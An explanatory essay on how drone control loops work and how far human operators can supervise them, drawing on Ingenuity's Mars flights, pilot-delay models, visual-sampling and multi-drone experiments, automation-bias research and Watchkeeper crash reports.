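Some designers keep large corrections out of the flight loops. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the drone that won a German competition for long flights without satellite navigation. It flew over new ground, so it could not rely on loop closures. Its flight loops used a camera and inertial sensors, which gave a smooth but drifting position. A separate program estimated the drone's true position by comparing the outlines of nearby buildings and trees with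 public height data. The program then moved the goal instead of correcting the position the flight loops used. If the drone was forty meters south of where the flight loops placed it, the program moved the goal forty meters north.

On the flight with the worst drift, which covered 1.3 kilometers, the correction reduced the typical error from 53 meters to 7. It reduced the error on six of the eight flights that Werner and colleagues list and increased it by one or two meters on the other two. The drone had to find flags near points on a printed map, and it began looking for each flag 15 meters from the expected spot. With an error of 53 meters, it could have flown steadily and still searched the wrong part of the forest.

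A drone can often still avoid trees despite such drift. It measured the nearby trees a moment ago, with almost the same position error, so its estimate of their distance is still about right. Drift is more dangerous near anything whose position comes from elsewhere, such as a no-fly zone or a power line on a stored map.

### Flight 6: pictures with the wrong times

Ingenuity, a small helicopter that traveled to Mars with the Perseverance rover, flew 72 times between 2021 and 2024. It matched ground features in each new picture with those in pictures taken moments before, so it used the matching and motion steps of SLAM without relying on a lasting map. Two of its flights show how problems with these steps can reach the flight loops.

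NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, explains what happened on the helicopter's sixth flight, on May 22, 2021. The control system used inertial measurements to adjust the helicopter 500 times a second. A camera photographed the ground 30 times a second to correct the drift. For each picture, the software read the timestamp, predicted where known features should appear at that time, and used the difference between the prediction and the picture to correct the helicopter's estimated position, velocity and tilt.

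About 54 seconds into the flight, one picture was lost. The loss alone would have mattered little, but every later picture arrived with the wrong time attached, so the software compared each one with a prediction for a different moment. At the planned speed of four meters per second, an error of just one frame, for instance, would have made the ground appear 13 centimeters from where the software predicted. The software treated the difference as a mistake in its estimates and repeatedly "corrected" them.

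The flight loops responded to these false corrections by making the helicopter speed up, slow down and tilt back and forth by more than 20 degrees, and its power use spiked. It still landed within about five meters of its target. The engineers had designed the control system to tolerate large errors, including timing errors. They had also programmed the helicopter to stop using the camera in the last part of the descent, and the swinging stopped when it did.

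*Resilient Spatial Perception for Autonomous Robots*, a Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, recommends relying on inertial sensors for continuity and using cameras and lidars to make corrections when their observations are reliable. Flight 6 shows how hard it can be to judge that reliability. Checking the images for sharpness would probably have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in their timestamps.

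### Flight 72: nothing to match

By January 2024, Ingenuity had reached an area of steep sand ripples with few stones or other features. Its January 6 flight ended in an emergency landing because of navigation trouble, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *‘The little helicopter that could’*, and the next flight, on January 18, was a short vertical hop to determine the helicopter's location.

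According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 meters, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds, its navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

On flight 6, the helicopter had done better without its camera at the very end. This time it lacked useful pictures for most of the descent, when it needed them to measure its sideways speed. In the scenario the investigators consider most likely, it came down while moving sideways too fast and hit the slope of a sand ripple. The impact tipped it over so abruptly that all four blades snapped. The vibration then tore off the rest of one blade, and the resulting power demand cut off communications. Other scenarios also fit the data. SpaceNews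 reported that Grip named the root cause as "degraded navigation due to visually bland terrain," possibly together with steep slopes.

Nobody could have stepped in during either flight, because a radio signal takes about nine minutes each way, even at Grip's round figure of 100 million miles for the distance to Earth. Flight 72 was over before its first signal could have arrived, and the pictures that showed the broken blades came six days later.

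### What an operator could see

An operator may have a live map with a symbol for the drone. The symbol usually marks the drone's estimated position, which the flight loops also use. In the system that Gaona and colleagues built, for example, the displayed path comes from the same estimate as the controller's feedback but is updated less often. If that estimate drifts, the symbol stays on the planned line while the drone leaves it.

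The operator can see signs of some faults. A wall that appears twice, side by side, on the map suggests that the drone drifted between two passes. A sudden shift in the path may come from a loop closure, but the operator can't tell from the shift alone whether the software recognized the right place. On a flight like Ingenuity's sixth, the operator would see the tilt swinging and the power use jumping, but strong wind or badly chosen gains could look much the same. On flight 72, the number of features the software was tracking would have given a more specific warning, if the display had included it and someone had been close enough to use it.

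The operator can also compare the camera picture with the map. If the drone's symbol on the map is over a road but the picture is full of trees, the position is wrong. Werner and colleagues did something similar after their competition flights. Satellite navigation was forbidden, so they had no record of the true path and reconstructed it by hand from camera and lidar footage. They could place the drone to within five meters where they recognized a building or other distinctive object. But over the sand ripples of flight 72, a person would have had little more to recognize than the software did.

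## Why one person cannot be in every loop at once

While an operator checks the mapping loop by comparing the camera picture with the map, the same drone may drift in a gust, reach a turn in its route, use more battery than planned and fly past the thing it came to photograph. Each of these events belongs to a different loop.

One person can set the goal of every loop, but acting in every cycle is much harder. Before takeoff, the farmer picks the height, the route, the overlap between pictures and the charge at which the drone should turn back, and each goal holds until the farmer changes it. If the farmer also had to approve every cycle of a rotation-rate loop that runs 250 times a second, a twenty-minute flight would require 300,000 approvals. At half a second each, they would take almost 42 hours.

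Many control loops in an unmanned vehicle are slow enough for a person to take part in any one of them, but problems arise when the same person has to take part in several at once.

### How delay limits a human controller

Aircraft designers need to predict how a pilot will respond, so they have measured pilots as if they were parts of a control system. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, describe a test in which an instructor pilot watched an error on a screen and tried to keep it at zero. The pilot controlled the speed of a simulated vehicle with a stiff stick held between thumb and forefinger, while a random-looking signal kept shifting the target.

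The pilot's stick movements were close to a scaled copy of the error, 0.14 seconds late. In other words, the pilot followed the proportional law with a delay τ:

u(t) = P · e(t − τ)

When the stick set the vehicle's acceleration instead of its speed, this no longer worked. The pilot had to respond to how fast the error was changing, and the delay tripled to 0.43 seconds. But the pilot and the vehicle together still behaved in much the same way, because the pilot had adapted to the vehicle. McRuer's crossover model describes this combined behavior:

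dy/dt = ω · e(t − τ)

Here y is the quantity under control, such as the vehicle's heading, and dy/dt is its rate of change. The crossover frequency ω, in radians per second (1 Hz is about 6.3 radians per second), measures how strongly the pilot and vehicle together correct an error. The vehicle closely follows target movements well below the crossover frequency and hardly follows those well above it.

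Without a delay, a higher ω would simply remove errors faster. With a delay, the pilot is always correcting an error from a moment ago. Suppose the vehicle is swinging from side to side and each correction comes a quarter of a swing late. The correction meant for the farthest point of the swing then takes effect as the vehicle crosses its target, and carries it just as far out on the other side. The swing never dies out. This happens when ω · τ equals π/2, so the loop is stable only if

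ω < π / (2τ)

A trained person's delay is roughly 0.25 seconds, which puts the limit at 6.3 radians per second, or 1 Hz. McRuer and Krendel report more precise measurements. When the stick set a speed, the delay was 0.18 seconds and the crossover frequency was 4.75 radians per second. When it set an acceleration, the delay was 0.33 seconds and the crossover frequency was 3.25 radians per second. In both cases the pilots stayed well below their limits. They were highly trained and gave the task their full attention, so most people would do worse.

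The radio link adds delay for a remote pilot. A picture sent from the drone to the ground through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometers up, takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, and the pilot's command takes as long to travel back. Compressing the video and relaying the signals add more delay. If we assume, for example, that the link adds one second in total, the whole delay is 1.25 seconds, and the limit falls to 1.26 radians per second, or 0.2 Hz.

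These limits are not update rates, so the figure to compare with them is a flight loop's crossover frequency. For a proportional loop that sets a rate of change, the crossover frequency is simply the gain. The table takes the default gains of the PX4 autopilot and replaces one loop at a time with a person who corrects just as strongly, while the computer keeps running the faster loops inside it:

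| Loop | Crossover frequency (radians per second) | Person on the spot, 0.25 s delay | Person on a satellite link, 1.25 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation rate | 16 or more | Unstable | Unstable |
| Tilt | 4 | Overshoots by 50% | Unstable |
| Velocity | 1.8 | Overshoots by about 1% | Unstable |
| Position | 0.95 | No overshoot | Overshoots by 69% |

The figure for rotation rate comes from the rule that an inner loop should respond at least four times as fast as the loop around it. The overshoots are calculated from the crossover model for a sudden change of setpoint, and a real drone's motors and filters would increase them.

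A pilot standing in the field could therefore take over the velocity and position loops, and could control the tilt, but only poorly. On the satellite link, the pilot could control only the position loop, and the drone would swing back and forth over its target point. The pilot could avoid the swings by correcting about a third as strongly, but the drone would then take about six seconds to correct 90% of an error. In *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, a summary of a NATO group's work on unmanned military vehicles, Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) also conclude, without calculations, that link delays may rule out manual control of the inner loops. They add that the link may also drop out, leaving the operator unable to see a problem or respond to it.

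The same model applies to cars, since at low or moderate speed the steering wheel sets how fast the car's heading changes. With a delay of 1.25 seconds, a remotely driven car at 10 meters per second travels 12.5 meters before a correction takes effect. In the model, the operator sees only the current error, which is a fair description of a pilot in gusts, since gusts come without warning. Drivers who can see the road ahead do better than the model predicts because they start to turn before there is any error.

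### How often a person has to look

Many loops are slower. A drone's route may need correcting every ten seconds, and its battery charge changes over minutes. Delay doesn't prevent a person from controlling these loops, but they have to check each one often enough to know its state.

John Senders, who studied how people watch instruments, proposed a way to calculate how often. He used a theorem about signals. If a signal contains no frequency above W, which engineers call its bandwidth, then 2W evenly spaced measurements a second are enough to reconstruct it. With fewer, a swing can come and go between two measurements. Senders treated the human eye as the measuring device, so a display with bandwidth W needs 2W looks a second. If each look at display i lasts dᵢ seconds, one person can keep up with all the displays only if

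2W₁d₁ + 2W₂d₂ + 2W₃d₃ + … ≤ 1

The left side is the share of the person's time that goes into looking. Here is an example with invented but plausible figures for one drone:

| What the operator watches | Bandwidth W | Length of a look | Share of the operator's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | 0.1 Hz | 1 s | 0.20 |
| Map quality | 0.05 Hz | 3 s | 0.30 |
| Camera picture | 0.1 Hz | 2 s | 0.40 |
| Health of the drone | 0.02 Hz | 2 s | 0.08 |
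| Total | | | 0.98 |
| Tilt | 1 Hz | 0.5 s | 1.00 |
| Total with tilt | | | 1.98 |

The four slow displays already take 98 percent of the operator's time. Watching the tilt as well would occupy a second person full-time, even though each look at it is the shortest in the table. These figures include only the time spent looking, not the time needed to think, type a command or answer the radio.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes an experiment, published by Senders in 1964, that shows how well the theory fits real people. For an hour a day over thirty days, five students watched four dials with randomly moving pointers and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a mark, while a camera recorded their eyes. The number of looks per second rose almost in a straight line with bandwidth, by 2.44 for each additional hertz, compared with the 2 that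 the theory predicts.

With six dials, the line was much flatter, with a slope of about 0.6. The bandwidths of the six dials add up to 1.2 Hz, so the theory requires 2.4 looks a second, but Senders's fitted line gives a total of only about 1.8. His participants looked at the fastest dial about half as often as they should have, and at the slowest about three times as often, possibly because they kept forgetting where the slow pointers were. An operator with too many displays may also neglect the one that changes fastest.

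Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 people and modern eye trackers, and their results closely resembled Senders's. The review *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* also concludes that his findings hold up. But people don't look at dials on a fixed schedule. How likely they were to look at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed. This makes sense because a pointer close to its mark needs another look sooner than one far away.

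The sum is too pessimistic for two reasons. A person who can read both a pointer's position and its speed may need only half as many looks. In the example, that would reduce the total with tilt from 1.98 to 0.99, which just fits if the operator does nothing but look. People also notice movement out of the corner of the eye. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) had 33 people watch the dials through a round window that followed their gaze and showed only the dial they were looking at. Without peripheral vision, the participants could no longer distribute their attention effectively.

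An operator can follow a moving pointer with peripheral vision, but can't use it to notice that a wall appears twice on the map or that the camera has passed a person lying under rubble. An alarm can help with some slow loops because the computer monitors them instead. The operator can ignore the battery until the alarm sounds, but isn't acting in the health loop until then.

### Choosing two responses at once

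An operator who can see and hear everything that matters still has to decide what to do about it. In a standard laboratory test, a person gets two signals in quick succession, each requiring its own fast response. The person responds late to the second signal, and the delay grows as the gap between the signals shrinks.

Alan Welford and other psychologists explained this by proposing that a person has a single channel and finishes dealing with one signal before starting on the next. Harold Pashler later argued that the bottleneck lies in choosing a response. On this view, a person can take in the second signal while choosing a response to the first, but can't choose both responses at once. For example, if each choice takes 0.3 seconds and the second signal comes 0.1 seconds after the first, the second choice has to wait 0.2 seconds.

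A wait of 0.2 seconds makes no difference to a decision about the route. In a loop that a person steers by hand, it would raise the delay from 0.25 to 0.45 seconds. If this happened at every correction, the limit in the crossover model would fall to 3.5 radians per second, and the tilt loop in the table above would become unstable.

The longer an operator works on one problem, the longer others can go unattended. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) reviews an experiment by Moray and Rotenberg in which people monitored four simulated heating systems. One system failed, and a second failed 75 seconds later. People took much longer to notice the second failure, apparently because they were still absorbed in the first. In a later experiment by Kerstholt and colleagues, people could stabilize a faulty system temporarily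 and deal with it afterward. Most didn't use this option, but some did, so part of the problem may be habit.

In a few laboratory experiments, people have done two tasks at once with almost no loss in performance, so the bottleneck isn't absolute. Researchers disagree about when this is possible, and tests with simple tones and buttons can't settle the question for someone operating a drone.

### One pilot with two drones

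Dixon, Wickens and colleagues tested it in a simulator experiment published in 2005. Thirty-six student pilots each flew one mission with a single drone and one with two, and each drone had its own screen, joystick and keypad. Each mission had ten legs. At the end of each, the pilot had to circle a building, zoom in and answer a question about it, such as where the tanks around it stood. Along the way, the pilot searched the camera picture for camouflaged bunkers and watched four gauges for faults.

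Flying was easy because the drones held their height and speed by themselves, there was no wind, and the pilot only had to turn them. Twelve pilots flew with this basic setup. For another twelve, a sound signaled each gauge fault and a recorded voice read out the instructions. The last twelve typed in the coordinates of the next building, and an autopilot steered the drone there without error.

The table gives the results for one drone and then for two:

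| Condition | Bunkers found | Faults noticed | Time to notice a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 57% → 40% | 85% → 73% | 7.2 s → 10.9 s |
| With sound | 45% → 28% | 92% → 98% | 3.6 s → 3.9 s |
| With autopilot | 92% → 79% | 93% → 83% | 8.3 s → 11.2 s |

The pilots steered two drones as accurately as one and answered questions about the buildings about as well. They protected the tasks they thought most important and did worse on the others, including the search for bunkers, which suffered in every condition.

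In the basic condition, some bunkers never appeared on the screen because the pilot had steered off course. Pilots found 76 percent of the bunkers that did appear when flying one drone and 52 percent when flying two. The autopilot did not search for bunkers, but it raised these figures to 92 and 79 percent, apparently by giving the pilots more time to look at the picture.

Sound made pilots much better at noticing faults but did not help them search. With sound, adding a second drone made almost no difference to how well they noticed faults.

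In the basic condition, when both drones needed a pilot's attention at once, the two overlapping jobs took longer than the same jobs done one after the other. The pilots seem to have switched back and forth, losing time with each switch. When a sound announced the faults, however, inspecting a target on one screen and handling a fault on the other took less time than the two jobs done separately. The pilots must have done some of the work in parallel, although there were too few such cases for a statistical test.

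A strict single channel would also mean that the earlier a second job arrived during the first, the longer it would wait. Wickens and colleagues found no such pattern, and concluded that a good model of the pilots would need single-channel processing in some situations and parallel processing in others.

Motivation also seemed to matter. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, pilots who were busy inspecting a target often failed to respond to the alarm sound. This time, the two best pilots in each group of six won prizes of ten and five dollars, and pilots did respond to the alarms. The researchers took this as a sign that the earlier pilots had ignored the alarms partly by choice. That is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison between two experiments with different pilots.

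Can one person control two drones, then? Their answer was "only a very qualified 'yes'," and it assumed automation that never failed.

### What skill can and cannot do

Pilots of ordinary aircraft routinely fly, navigate and talk to air traffic control at the same time, and any account of human limits has to be consistent with this.

Part of the explanation is that some loops fit inside others. A pilot who wants to climb raises the nose, so the height loop sets a target for the pitch loop. McRuer and Krendel describe experiments in which pilots ran both loops at once. Both loops concern the same motion, and one stick movement serves both. But when pilots had to look back and forth between instruments, they corrected more weakly and less consistently.

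Practice also helps. The engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished skilled behavior, which is almost automatic, from behavior that requires knowledge and reasoning. An experienced pilot levels the wings without thinking, much as a driver stays in lane. At a 2018 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings described how mastering basic skills frees mental capacity for following rules, then for using knowledge and finally for expertise.

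Finally, some tasks get in each other's way less than others. Christopher Wickens's multiple-resource theory holds that people have several partly separate mental resources. The theory makes four distinctions:

- perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out a response
- seeing uses different resources from hearing
- looking straight at something uses different resources from seeing it at the edge of vision
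- thinking about space uses different resources from thinking in words

Two tasks interfere more if they need the same resources. Driving while listening to the news is easier than driving while reading it. Flying and talking also go together well, because flying uses the eyes, the hands and a sense of space, while talking uses the ears, the voice and words. The theory also explains the effect of the alarm sounds in the two-drone experiment, which a theory of general effort alone could not.

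These explanations help least when several loops call for judgment. Suppose the rescue team's operator sees a doubled wall on the map just as something that might be a hand appears in the camera picture. Both are spatial problems that need a close look and a decision, and the operator can't usefully take in either one by ear. Practice can't make either decision automatic, because the next doubled wall will look different and may turn out to be two real walls.

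Judgments like these can be hard even one at a time. Wickens and colleagues mention a study by Gugerty and Brooks in which drone pilots, with no other task to do, used a map and a camera view to work out which side of a building a parking lot was on. For some camera directions, the pilots were right less than half the time.

Drones also take away much of the advantage that skill gives a pilot. Cummings explained at the workshop that skilled tasks are usually the easiest to automate, and those that depend on expertise are the hardest. On most drones, the computer has already taken over the flying that an experienced pilot could do without thinking. The human still has to handle the map, the camera picture and occasional faults, which compete for the same attention. Handing the flying back to the human would make this worse. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple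 UAV Command and Control*, flying a drone by hand takes up so much mental capacity that little is left for navigation and the mission, and mistakes in dividing attention among the loops contributed to numerous crashes of the Predator, a large military drone.

An operator can switch between loops. Most loops that need judgment are slow, so a person may be able to settle the question about the map and then go back to the camera. But while the operator studies the map, the search of the camera picture has to stop, wait or continue without them. If the drone keeps flying and the search has no automatic backup, the operator may never see what the camera passed in that time.

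### Dividing the loops among a crew

Militaries avoid part of the problem with larger drones by dividing the work among several people. Cummings and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the Predator and the smaller Shadow each needed a crew of two. Wickens and colleagues describe a team of four for the US Army's Hunter and Shadow drones. One person commanded the mission, another handled only takeoff and landing, a third flew the drone and monitored its health, and a fourth operated the camera, looked for targets and reported them.

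The last two jobs are related in the same way as the drone's own loops. The camera operator, who works in the mission loop, asks for a new flight path when a target is hard to see, and the pilot flies it. Each can concentrate on one part of the work, but passing every request between two people also takes time.

In 2003, the Army planned to merge these two jobs and eventually give the remaining operator several vehicles. That operator would have to leave more of the work inside the loops to the computer.

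## Supervising the loops from outside

Once the computer runs the loops, the operator's job is to notice when something goes wrong and deal with it, instead of steering the drone or checking each correction. Even with a single vehicle, the operator has to complete several steps before the problem causes harm.

### A time budget for one fault

Suppose a fault develops in one of the loops. The operator has to notice it, find out which loop it is in, choose a response and carry it out. The response then needs some time to work. If these steps take t₁ to t₅ seconds and the fault would cause harm after T seconds, supervision works only if

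t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ < T

A slow fault might be a battery cell that begins to fail when the farmer's drone has 60 percent of its charge left. The charge then falls by six percentage points a minute, so the farmer has 500 seconds before it reaches 10 percent and the drone lands wherever it is, perhaps on a road.

For a fast fault, take a drone hovering two meters from the wall of a mine when dust blinds its lidar. It now has only its inertial sensors. If they have the acceleration error of 0.44 meters per second squared from the earlier example of a lidar failure, the drone drifts ½ · 0.44 · t² meters in t seconds, and reaches the wall after three seconds. The times for the operator's steps are invented but plausible:

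| Step | Falling battery | Lost position near a wall |
|---|---|---|
| t₁: notice the fault | 120 s (two looks at the gauge, a minute apart) | 1 s |
| t₂: find the loop | 60 s | 2 s |
| t₃: choose a response | 20 s | 1 s |
| t₄: act | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| t₅: the response takes effect | 120 s (the flight home) | 1 s |
| Total | 325 s | 5.5 s |
| Time to harm, T | 500 s | 3 s |

The farmer has almost three minutes to spare. But if they go five minutes without looking at the gauge, the total rises to 505 seconds and the drone comes down just short of home.

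The farmer could also skip the second step, because a weak cell, a headwind and a sticking motor all drain the battery, and flying home is a good response to any of them. In the mine, the operator has to know which loop has failed, because the return button relies on the position estimate the drone has lost. They need to switch to a mode that works without a position, such as PX4's Altitude mode, and tilt the drone away from the wall.

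An alarm that identifies the fault might cut the first two steps to a combined half second. The total would then be three seconds, which still leaves no margin. With a fault this fast, the computer has to respond first, for example by switching to another sensor.

Sometimes the operator reacts, but the response takes effect too late. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026) describes a drone that stalled while changing from vertical to winged flight. An observer tried to release its parachute by remote control, but the drone hit the ground before the canopy could fill and slow it.

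Finding the faulty loop can be hard because a fault in one place may first show up in another. In December 2020, both engines of a Tekever AR5 stopped while the drone was circling near Lydd airport in Kent. The crew in the control station first noticed that it was flying in the wrong direction, which looks like a navigation problem. According to the AAIB's *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2021), none of them reported seeing or hearing an alarm. A second pilot, standing outside, realized he couldn't hear the engines. He tried the throttles, got no response, took control and landed the drone safely. The AAIB found that the probable cause was a data error on board.

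After a more recent accident, the operating company changed both the computer's work and the human's. In December 2025, a navigation fault took a test drone outside its permitted area over Salisbury Plain, and the crew ended the flight once they had confirmed that the drone was over a safe place. According to the AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J, UAS registration N-A* (2026), the company then added software that can switch to other navigation sources and a clear alert for the pilot when something is wrong with the position data. Switching sources can make the first two steps unnecessary, and the alert shortens them when they are still needed.

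### Why watching is hard

The times in the table hold only if the operator is paying attention and understands what they see. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation undermines both.

Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who may end up with the hardest ones. The operator also has to take over when the automation fails, which may call for more skill than usual, but people who rarely control a process by hand get out of practice. While the automation is working, the operator has to monitor it, and Bainbridge cited vigilance research suggesting that even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

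If a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than people do, the person checking those decisions may have no good way of telling whether they are right.

The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) lists similar problems, including boredom, lost skills and network delays, and concludes that being on the loop will almost certainly not enable anyone to question and stop the machine. That is true of the drone near the wall, but it goes too far as a general conclusion, because the farmer with the failing battery has minutes to think and a working button.

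Even an attentive operator may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system despite evidence against it. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that, because of this bias, putting a human in front of a military AI system can create a false sense of security.

Operators can also lose situation awareness, so they no longer know what is happening, what it means or what is likely to happen next. Endsley, an engineer who has studied this for decades, divides the resulting problem into detecting that the system has failed and understanding its state. These are roughly the first two steps of the time budget.

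Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions in five conditions, ranging from no help to full automation by an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem. When the system failed, participants had to decide by themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slow decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control over the decisions were less affected. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that participants had gone from working out the problem themselves to watching the system's answers.

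The amount of automation had a rank correlation of −0.84 with both performance after the failure and situation awareness, on a scale where +1 means two rankings have the same order and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Its correlation with workload was zero, so in this experiment automation made people less aware without making their work feel any easier.

Results from cars are less consistent. In a partly automated car, the driver supervises software that steers and controls the speed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, set out to combine the existing experiments because the findings were mixed. Some experiments had found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. Some had found that automation changed workload for the worse, while others had found about the same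 workload as in manual driving.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If automation reduces awareness, then more of it should help while it works and hurt when it fails. Linda Onnasch and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if the computer did more of a given kind of work, or if it went beyond gathering and analyzing information to choosing and carrying out actions. These are the average rank correlations with the degree of automation:

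| Measure | Number of experiments | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The pattern holds on average, but individual experiments vary a lot. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, situation awareness (+0.60) and workload (+0.80) both rose with more automation, the opposite of both averages.

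Onnasch and colleagues considered one result especially promising. In the six experiments that compared automation that only supplies information with automation that also chooses an action, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. They concluded that people who might have to take over should keep some part in choosing the actions. That is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is thin, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and members of the same team carried out both.

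Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic objection, which is that they doubt such experiments can predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, they argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, because their behavior emerges from the interaction of many parts. They would rather study complex work directly and derive design principles from that. They were replying to Kaber, who was himself worried that experiments on levels of automation so often disagreed.

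This objection has some support, because most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three of the experiments used experts in a realistic simulation. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that experts differed, but three experiments are too few to show much. The trade-off seems real in the laboratory, but its size for a trained crew with a real drone is still uncertain.

### Approving an action or vetoing it

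A designer who wants to keep a human involved in choosing actions can have the computer wait for approval (management by consent) or act unless vetoed (management by exception). Ruff and colleagues compared the two in experiments with up to four drones, published in 2002 and 2004. According to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, management by consent led to better situation awareness, performance and trust. In the 2002 results, it also did better than manual control.

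But management by consent takes more of the operator's time. Later work by Cummings and Mitchell, which Cummings and colleagues also review, found that operators' performance under consent could drop sharply as their workload grew. Management by exception could improve performance when operators had to schedule and carry out high-level tasks for several drones.

An operator who is asked for consent may give it without thinking. In experiments by Dunlap and colleagues (2006), simulated combat drones proposed plans that the operator could accept, reject or replace. The proposals were usually right, and operators got into the habit of accepting them. At higher levels of automation, the drones attacked more things that were not targets.

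Management by exception depends heavily on how long operators have to veto an action. The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down missiles and aircraft, worked this way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Operators had about 15 seconds to veto a shot. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

Cummings and colleagues treat these shootdowns as a case of automation bias, and they cite laboratory evidence that people tend to approve a computer's recommendations even when the computer is unreliable. But they also report that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators admitted to a lack of training. An operator who distrusted the computer would have had to find better information elsewhere within 15 seconds. Bias may well have contributed, but these problems could have led to the same result without it.

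More time can make a veto meaningful. The Carnegie Council's article describes how Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had thirty minutes to assess a warning of a nuclear attack in 1983 and judged it to be a false alarm.

### Two Watchkeeper crashes

A person can fail to intervene when needed, but can also cause an accident by intervening after misreading what an automatic function is doing.

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance drone with a wingspan of eleven meters. It takes off, flies and lands automatically. The crew sit in a converted container on the ground and send commands to the onboard computer, which moves the control surfaces.

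On June 13, 2018, the Watchkeeper drone WK050 landed too far along the runway at West Wales Airport and veered to the right. Its computer did not detect the landing. As the drone neared the end of the runway, the computer aborted the landing and powered up the engine, and the drone climbed away. When it was 12 meters up, the pilot cut the engine. The drone glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 meters beyond the landing point.

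The Ministry of Defence (2019) released its report on the crash after a freedom-of-information request, but removed some details to protect its relations with allies and a contractor's commercial interests. According to BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals*, the report named the engine cut as the cause. If the crew had done nothing, the drone would have completed its climb and could have made another approach.

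The computer had made a mistake about the landing, but the climb that followed was working properly when the pilot stopped it by cutting the engine. Cutting the engine might have been a good response if the drone had been about to run off the end of the runway.

When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps their hands off the stick because the computer sets the climb angle more reliably than the pilot would. Under the Navy's flight manual, which Kahn quotes, the pilot must "remain out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely.

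The crew in an earlier Watchkeeper crash had much more time to work out what the computer was doing. On November 2, 2015, WK006 was returning in thick fog to Boscombe Down, an airfield in southern England. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) reconstructs its landing from onboard data.

A Watchkeeper has no switch on its main wheels that tells the computer it has landed. When its laser altimeters measure a height of less than a meter, the computer starts looking for the jolt and the drop of the nose that normally come with a touchdown. Once it registers that the drone is on the ground, it pushes the nose down so that the front wheel grips the runway. (There is a switch on the nose gear, but its job is to turn off equipment such as the radar, and the flight computer doesn't use it.)

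On the first approach, the drone was about a hundred meters up, but its lasers reflected off cloud just below it and measured less than a meter. The computer began checking for touchdown. When the landing did not progress within 2.8 seconds, the computer aborted the approach and showed the crew the message "Land Status Timeout." The same thing happened on the second approach.

Another check should have detected that the drone was apparently too close to the ground, but the crew had switched it off before the first approach. Their reference cards recommended this in cloud, which often set off false warnings. They now selected Master Override, which stops the computer from aborting a landing for any reason. The third approach ended like this:

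| Seconds before impact | Height | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 110 m | The lasers reflected off cloud again, and the computer began looking for a touchdown |
| 61 | – | The drone's motion met the test for a touchdown, and then for a bounce |
| 59 | – | The time limit passed, but the override prevented an abort |
| 58.5 | 99 m | The computer registered that the drone was on the ground |
| 22.5 | 41 m | The computer rejected the laser measurements as faulty, but still had the drone registered as on the ground |
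| 1.5 | 7 m | The computer pushed the nose down to put weight on the front wheel |
| 0 | 0 m | The drone hit the runway with its nose pointing 35 degrees down |

In both aborted landings, the computer had started a landing procedure in midair, and the system's protection stopped it. The crew removed that protection when they selected the override, but the original fault remained.

The message "Land Status Timeout" did little to help the crew find the fault, because it referred to a time limit when the problem was a height measurement. The crew had reasons to hurry, since the weather was poor and they had booked a half-hour slot for the landing. But they had time to investigate. The drone had taken off with enough fuel for about 14 hours and had been flying for less than five.

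A similar crash had happened in October 2014, when the computer of another Watchkeeper, WK031, registered a touchdown too early and pitched the drone into the ground. The system indicated to the crew that the drone had landed, and they learned of the crash from a radio call, FlightGlobal reported.

### What better displays and alerts can do

The best evidence for alerts concerns the first step, noticing a fault. In the two-drone experiment, alarm sounds helped pilots notice faults much sooner but did not help them search for bunkers, so an alert helps with the fault it signals and perhaps with little else.

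There is less evidence about the second step. Onnasch and colleagues mention research suggesting that people respond better to a failure if a display clearly shows what the automation is doing. They looked for this effect in their 18 experiments and did not find it, but warned that they had too few to rule it out.

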